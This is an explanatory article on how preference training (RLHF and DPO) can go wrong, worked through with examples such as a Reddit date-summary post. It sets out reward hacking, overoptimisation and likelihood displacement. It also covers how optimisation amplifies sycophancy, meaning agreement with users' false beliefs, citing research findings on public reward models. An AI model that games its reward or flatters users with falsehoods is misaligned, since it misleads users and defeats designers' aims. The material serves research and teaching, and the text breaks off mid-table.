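# Reward hacking and unintended probability shifts in preference-trained language models

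## How language models are trained on human preferences

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is hard to steer, so developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better, and the training adjusts the model to fit their choices. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF uses people's choices to train a separate model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

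Either method can move a model away from what its designers wanted. A model may earn higher scores while its answers get worse, which is a case of *reward hacking*. The probability of the answers that people preferred may also fall while the training metrics steadily improve, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*.

Christiano and colleagues set out the RLHF method in 2017, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to summarize forum posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI then used it to train its InstructGPT models to follow general instructions, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the direct method from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*.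 The equations have hardly changed since, and Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) still begin from them in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*.

### One prompt and two answers

Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a post by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach. One summary of the post, A, mentions that this is a first date, that the pair are cycling and that the writer is nervous. Another, B, mentions the beach and the girl but not the cycling or the first date. A labeller (a person paid to judge answers) reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. If the labeller picks A, the prompt, with A as the *chosen answer* and B as the *rejected answer*, forms a *preference pair*. The project released 64,832 such comparisons.

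B came from a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no further training. SFT trains a model to imitate given answers, in this case summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For InstructGPT, hired contractors wrote the answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. SFT normally comes before preference training, which then uses the SFT model as a *reference model*, a fixed starting point for measuring how far the model being trained has moved.

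### The probability of an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the post $x$, the network computes a raw number for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into positive probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

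$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_k$ the answer's $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ everything before it in the answer.

Such products get small very quickly. If each token of a thirty-token summary has probability 0.3, the whole summary has a probability of about $2\times10^{-16}$, even if it is a good summary. Researchers therefore work with logarithms. The log-probability of the same summary is $30\times\ln 0.3\approx-36$, which a computer handles easily, and the contributions of single tokens add instead of multiplying. Differences are also easier to interpret, because a fall of 1 in log-probability always makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, any probability that one answer loses goes to others, and much of the discussion of DPO concerns which answers gain it.

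### From choices to a score

A single choice between A and B gives no measure of how much better A is. To get from choices to numbers, RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people choose between two answers with probabilities that depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},\qquad t=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

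When two answers have equal rewards, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. When the rewards differ by 1, the labeller prefers the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% when they differ by 2. The first answer's reward minus the second's equals the natural log of the odds that the labeller will prefer the first.

A *reward model* is a network trained to estimate this hidden reward. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove the layer that produces token probabilities and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

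$$L_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer. A reward model that scores A and B equally incurs a loss of 0.69 on the pair. If it puts A ahead by 1 the loss drops to 0.31, and if it puts B ahead by 1 the loss is 1.31. The labellers for InstructGPT did not judge single pairs but ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

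The loss depends only on the differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The scores are also affected by disagreements among labellers. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when comparing a pair of answers, which the project considered high for such a varied task.

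### The RLHF objective

Training a language model to maximise the reward model's score and nothing else would invite it to wander off to answers unlike any that the labellers judged. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models give the same distribution of answers and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

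A large *penalty weight* β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β allows stronger optimisation. Developers can fix β or vary it during training to reach a target KL, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Another formulation, used by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, maximises expected reward while keeping the KL below some amount $K$.

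Notation varies between papers. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write τ for the penalty weight in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, while Aouad and colleagues use β for the noise in labellers' choices. Here, β always means the penalty weight. Where a paper uses β for optimisation pressure, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation, it appears here as 1/β.

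OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this maximisation in both the summarisation and the InstructGPT work. Ordinary gradient methods do not apply directly, because an answer is a series of discrete draws and one cannot differentiate through a draw, so PPO works by trial. The current model generates an answer, the reward model scores the complete answer, and the program subtracts β times the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained and reference models. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It also limits how far one update can move the model, which is why it is called "proximal". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this limit acts as a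 second, implicit penalty. It ties the model to its own recent version, which slows the drift from the starting point even when β is zero.

*Best-of-n* sampling needs no such machinery. The program draws $n$ answers from the reference model, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The weights of the language model stay as they were, but the distribution of delivered answers shifts, and one can compute by how much. Rank every answer by the share $u$ of reference answers that it beats. For a single draw $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. As long as no single answer takes up a noticeable share of the probability, the divergence between the two is

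$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence for best-of-n is 1.8 nats at $n=16$, 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 at $n=60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. The method generates $n$ answers for every one it delivers. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward.

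### The exact optimum

For any reward function the RLHF objective has a solution that one can write down:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives, for a given prompt, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

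To illustrate the formula, suppose the Reddit post has three possible summaries: A, B and an invented one, C, which promises good swimming weather although the post rules out swimming. The designers would score A at 1 and the other two at 0. The reward model also scores A at 1 and B at 0, but it mistakenly scores C at 2.

| | Designers' rating | Reward-model score | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
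|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average score | | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| Average rating | | | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| KL (nats) | | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

With moderate optimisation, the score and the rating both rise. With strong optimisation, the score nearly doubles again but the rating collapses, because almost all the probability is now on C. The reward model scores A correctly and above B, yet at β = 0.25 A ends up far less likely than it was at the start. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a threshold that depends on all the other answers, so an answer can score higher than its rival in the preference pair and still lose probability.

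In practice nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round $Z(x)$. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of the optimal language model alone. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, exactly as for a reward model, yields the DPO loss:

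$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $s_\theta$, which is β times the log ratio of an answer's probability under the two models, is called the *implicit reward* because it takes the place of the reward. Training uses a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model or newly sampled answers. Each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and the push is strongest on pairs where the implicit reward is still higher for the rejected answer.

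Calandriello and colleagues call DPO and RLHF mathematically equivalent because they share an optimum when one minimises the loss over the whole population of comparisons. Real datasets, however, are finite and contain a handful of answers per prompt. RLHF with PPO keeps sampling from the current model and applies the KL penalty to those samples, whereas the offline DPO loss evaluates the model only on the answers in the dataset.

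The loss also does not specify how the gap between the two answers should widen. For example, with β = 0.1, a model that starts out identical to the reference has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. If training then lowers the log-probability of A by 4 and that of B by 16, the difference inside σ becomes $0.1\times(-4+16)=1.2$ and the loss drops to 0.26, even though A is now about 55 times less likely than before.

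### Intention, score and probability

The beach post illustrates three things that people easily confuse when they say that a model "learned the preferences". The first is the designers' intention, which is to get summaries that convey the post faithfully. The second is the score that training optimises, which is explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO. The third is the probability that the model assigns to each particular answer, such as A.

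Scores can diverge from what researchers intend even before any training of the language model, when people give their judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported a mismatch between the quality its researchers wanted and what their labellers actually judged, and Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and constant feedback. The InstructGPT project told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. Its labellers also had to guess what other people had meant by the prompts they wrote. A reward model then adds its own errors, such as the score of 2 for summary C.

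In this literature, the *proxy reward* is the score being optimised, and the *gold reward* is the standard that stands for true quality. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. *Overoptimisation* is a narrower term for the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Many authors use the terms interchangeably, but reward hacking can occur without overoptimisation if a model picks up a bad habit that the reward model overvalues while its answers improve on average. In the toy example, C gains at both values of β, but the average rating falls only at the smaller one. When researchers plot gold reward against the square root of the KL and fit a curve, they obtain two constants, here called *a* and *b*. Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, as do Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling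 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law alone does not predict that the gold reward will decline. Gao and colleagues work through the mildest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. The expected gold reward keeps rising, but by only the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ of the gain in proxy reward, which is half if the two variances are equal. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must be of another kind, such as large errors concentrated on answers that optimisation makes common. Aouad and colleagues accordingly describe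 overoptimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers, from before training to after, when training has reduced the preference loss. The same test applies to a single pair. When training starts from the reference model, as it usually does in DPO, an answer has lost probability exactly when its implicit reward is negative. Pipano and colleagues use the term "probability displacement" and have in mind the case where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fall towards zero, but the definition of Razin and colleagues requires only that those of the chosen answers fall.

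Whether such a fall harms the user depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues call the displacement *benign* if the probability moves from A to another faithful summary, and *catastrophic* if it moves to much worse summaries, such as one in which the writer has called off the date.

Reward hacking and displacement require different evidence to detect. Reward can rise whether or not the model is reward hacking, so detecting it requires a standard other than the reward, such as fresh human judgements. Displacement can be detected by comparing the model's own log-probabilities before and after training. Answers need to be judged only afterwards, to find out what the model now produces in place of the chosen ones.

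## Theory: when maximising a learned reward makes unwanted answers more likely

The RLHF objective has a known optimum, so we can work out how perfect optimisation would change an answer's probability. An answer becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, which means that even perfect optimisation can make a chosen answer less likely.

Take a prompt with three possible answers. Labellers compared A with B and chose A, and nobody judged C.

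| | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 4 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| B (rejected) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| C (in no pair) | 3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Threshold $\beta\log Z$ | | | 1.16 | 1.71 | 2.22 |

The reward model has learned the pair correctly, and at β = 1 the optimum makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, but A's own probability has halved. Training puts 73% of the probability on C, whether its score of 3 is correct or a mistake. This is the intended result if C really is the best answer.

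The threshold also rises as 1/β increases. The log-probability of an answer changes with 1/β at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward under the current model, so the answer gains probability only while it scores above that average. The average keeps rising until all the probability is on the highest-scoring answers. In the table, the average under the reference model is exactly 1, so A does not gain at any β. In the earlier example of the beach post, summary A started above the average, so its probability rose from 0.30 to 0.38, then fell to 0.05 after the average passed its reward.

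### Traits that go with high scores

Designers usually worry less about a single answer than about a habit that many answers share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how optimisation changes the frequency of any such trait. Their main case is sycophancy: endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear although it is wrong. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

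$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The trait $g$ becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's answers. This follows because the average of $g$ at the optimum is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$ leaves the covariance divided by $Z$. The theorem assumes that $g$ is bounded and that training reaches the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates.

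For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result is easiest to use as a change in odds. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it can. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point above every correcting one. Maximising the reward then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/\beta}$. Agreement rises to about 40% at 1/β = 1 and about 65% at 1/β = 2. This increase comes from the constant bonus for agreeing with the user, not from a higher reward for the claim about muscle in particular.

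If a reference model rarely agrees with the false belief, moderate optimisation raises its rate of agreement only slightly. Shapira and colleagues point out that the size of the shift depends on the product of the two base rates, which is close to zero for a confident model. Stronger optimisation can still produce a large shift. With a gap of 1 point, a model that starts out agreeing in 0.1% of its answers agrees in 0.3% at 1/β = 1 but in 96% at 1/β = 10.

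Under weak optimisation, only average rewards matter, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most and can reverse this effect. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 1% of the correcting answers score 4, agreement rises from 20% to 31% at 1/β = 1, then falls to 6% at 1/β = 2. If the roles were swapped, a few brilliantly written sycophantic answers could become the most likely outputs even though the reward model favours correction on average. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts whether agreement rises or falls early in training, but is less reliable by the end.

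Best-of-n sampling follows a similar formula. If $U$ is the share of reference answers that an answer matches or beats on reward, the frequency of the trait changes by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,U^{n-1})$. This is exact for best-of-n as used in practice, provided that no two answers tie on reward. If the 20% of answers that agree with the user were also the top-scoring 20%, best-of-4 would return an agreeing answer 59% of the time.

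### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but does not create it. To find its origin, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

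where $y_1$ is an agreeing and $y_0$ a correcting answer, both from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards, so a reward model that fits people's choices perfectly has an average reward gap of exactly $B(x)$. A gap of 1 point corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. Much milder preferences matter too if the optimisation is strong. If raters choose agreement over correction in 60% of every kind of mixed pair, the gap is only 0.41, but at 1/β = 5 it takes the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%.

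The bias concerns agreement with whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for prompts that express opposite views on the same topic. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate would not remove it.

The win rate alone does not determine the sign of the average log-odds. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat their corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are slightly negative, at −0.08, because the bad answers lose so heavily.

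The equality between bias and gap also requires unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to represent any scores, and human choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, which they may not. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the bias is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They then prove that the gap is still positive under an imperfect fit if the bias is large enough. If all the choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are off by ε on average, a bias of $B$ gives a gap of at least $B-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, any bias above about 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. People would show a bias of that size if they preferred the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

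Raters may have this bias because they prefer supportive answers, and human studies have found that raters favour answers that match the user's views. Raters may also share the user's misconception and pick the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

### Reward tilts in public models

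To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of sycophancy tests, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. In others the model has already answered, and the user objects and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

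Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. By the theorem, optimisation should make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-n sampling from an SFT model that had not written any of the 128 answers. Larger values of $n$ produced more sycophancy where the measured tilt favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the results could be expected to match the prediction to some extent. But the check shows that a gap measured on answers written to instruction carries over to the ordinary answers of another model. The SFT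 model also became more sycophantic after further training with PPO, although this compares only one pair of models.

Style may account for part of the tilt. An instruction to support the user probably makes answers warmer and less hedged as well as more agreeable, and reward models may score warm answers higher whether or not they agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. They also tested only small public reward models, so their figures cannot be applied to the larger proprietary ones used in commercial systems.

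### When quality falls and when it merely lags

A model can become more sycophantic while its answers improve on average. To find out when average quality itself declines, one can put the gold reward in the place of $g$. Shapira and colleagues prove a lemma, in the course of their argument, that gives the effect of strengthening the optimisation slightly:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{gold}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\text{gold},\,\text{proxy})$$

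The proxy reward meanwhile rises at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. Overoptimisation therefore begins when the covariance between gold and proxy reward becomes negative across the *current* model's answers. A good correlation across the reference model's answers guarantees improvement only in the first steps.

For the beach post, the designers' rating and the reward model's score have a correlation of 0.49 among the reference model's summaries, so the average rating rises at first. It peaks near β = 1.1, where the model's average score reaches 1, the score of the good summary A. After that, probability shifts from A to the overrated summary C, and the average rating falls while the average score keeps rising.

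The effect of maximising a proxy reward depends on how its errors relate to true quality. The proxy reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the gold reward and $X$ is the error. In the mildest case, which Gao and colleagues discuss as *regressional Goodhart*, the error is normally distributed noise independent of quality. Expected quality then rises steadily with the proxy score, and if $V$ and $X$ have equal variances, half the gain in score is a gain in quality. The same holds approximately if the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow range.

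If the error X is independent of quality V, then for a given β the distribution of quality at the optimum is the same as if the reward model made no errors, because the factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. The errors only add KL divergence that doesn't improve quality. When both are normally distributed with equal variances, half of the divergence goes into selecting for error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if error and quality are independent, neither has an extreme tail, and quality has no upper limit, then the average gold reward grows without bound as β goes to zero. Under these conditions, true quality lags behind the score but never falls as β decreases.

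A shortage of preference data can stop the gains altogether. Aouad and colleagues imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. They prove that no method of using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can improve the average gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

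The limit set by the data comes from the number of answers compared. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because the theory treats answers as independent draws, these comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the best possible result is the highest of the $2pM$ relevant draws. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the bound is 3.9σ, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.5σ. Increasing the KL budget beyond $\log(1+2pM)$, which is 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons, cannot raise the bound, though it may well raise the proxy reward. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, which the theory represents only crudely through $p$.

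### Errors concentrated on bad answers

Quality falls only if the reward model's error depends on the kind of answer. Gao and colleagues use the term *extremal Goodhart* for failures that occur when optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, and optimisation lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They expected this mechanism to be the main cause of the declining gold reward in their experiments, because independent noise would have produced only steady gains. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test the mechanism.

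An error can do the same damage even if it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers perfectly when their quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those in between. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer. Answers that score at least 1.2 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average only 0.34. As the required score increases further, the average approaches 1, the top of the range where errors occur, and not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. With either limit, unlimited selection yields at most a modest gain in quality.

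So showing that a reward model is unbiased is not enough. Its errors must also be no larger on poor answers than on good ones, or at least too small to put poor answers at the top of the ranking.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from such errors by keeping the model close to the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when rewards are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, as it does for incomes or insurance losses. For such rewards, given any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, there is a model whose average reward exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below the limit.

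The construction is straightforward. Pick a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$, scaling down everything else slightly. These answers contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, and the cost in KL is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\text{ref}}(r>t)}$$

Suppose the reference model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and $c=5$. At $t=1{,}000$, the modified model gives an overrated answer, one scoring above $t$, once in 200 tries, and the divergence is 0.07 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it does so five times in a million, and the divergence is about 0.00014 nats. In both cases, the expected reward rises by at least 5. If the tail were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 5 nats however large $t$ was.

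If the extreme scores are errors, this gain in reward does not reflect better answers. Nearly all answers are the same as before, so as long as true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, where the reward goes to infinity while the answers are no better than the reference model's. "Catastrophic" here means that all benefit is lost, not that the answers become worse than the reference model's. The formula for the exact optimum does not apply in this case, because $Z(x)$ is infinite for every β when rewards have a heavy upper tail.

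The proof requires heavy tails and a finite average reward, but does not require error and quality to be independent. It shows that such models exist, but does not show that training would find them. A language model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The result matters in practice only if rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

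Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the result for the larger model on random strings was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are small by current standards, so heavy tails may exist elsewhere.

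If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should never decline, but Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were dependent, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails. If they are right about dependence, the KL penalty deserves less credit for RLHF's successes than people often give it, because it comes with no guarantee when error depends on quality.

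### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect reward, such as one that leaves out some details, can be harmless. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of models, or policies, in opposite orders, so that the proxy reward is higher for one and the gold reward is higher for the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy reward can never lower the gold reward.

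They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

A language model assigns probabilities to answers, and training can adjust these by small amounts in any direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for sets of models that can be adjusted in this way, a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks the models even slightly differently from the gold reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every model the same value.

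A model's average reward is linear in the probabilities of its answers, so a proxy can rank every answer correctly and still rank models wrongly. For example, a proxy might score answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 3, while their gold rewards are 1, 0 and 2. Both put C first, A next and B last. A model that gives C 40% of the time and B otherwise has a higher average proxy reward than one that always gives A (1.2 against 1), but a lower average gold reward (0.8 against 1). To rank models correctly, the proxy must also get the relative sizes of the differences between answers right.

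The impossibility result still holds if we consider only models that come close to maximising the proxy, or only models that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation, because both restrictions leave room for small changes in every direction. For a finite list of models, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward has another that is unhackable with respect to it, is non-constant and ranks the models differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted. The models must not all lie on one line, because along a line two non-constant rewards can only agree everywhere or disagree everywhere. The paper also generalises the impossibility result by showing that wherever some small change to a model would raise one average reward and lower the other, there are two models on which the rewards disagree.

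The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a maximum answer length fits these assumptions if the state is the text so far. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of models in opposite orders, no matter how small the difference or how unlikely training is to encounter those models. A proxy can therefore count as hackable because it undervalues some excellent but complicated behaviour that optimisation would never have discovered. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend limiting the optimisation and validating the resulting model before deployment.

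Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more lenient definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that correlate with the gold reward over the reference model's behaviour, and call such a proxy hackable if the model that maximises it earns less gold reward than the reference model. The reward model in the beach example is also hackable in this sense. It has a correlation of 0.49 with the designers' rating, but a model that maximises it without a penalty always gives summary C, which is rated 0, while the reference model averages 0.30. With a penalty weight of 1, the same reward model produces an average rating of 0.38, which is better than the reference model's.

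## Theory: why DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer

The exact RLHF optimum can make a chosen answer less likely when other answers score higher. DPO can do so even when no other answer is better, because its loss decreases whenever the rejected answer's log-probability falls more than the chosen answer's.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.40, the rejected answer 0.20, and all other answers a total of 0.40. The table shows two models that fit this one comparison equally well at β = 1.

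| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
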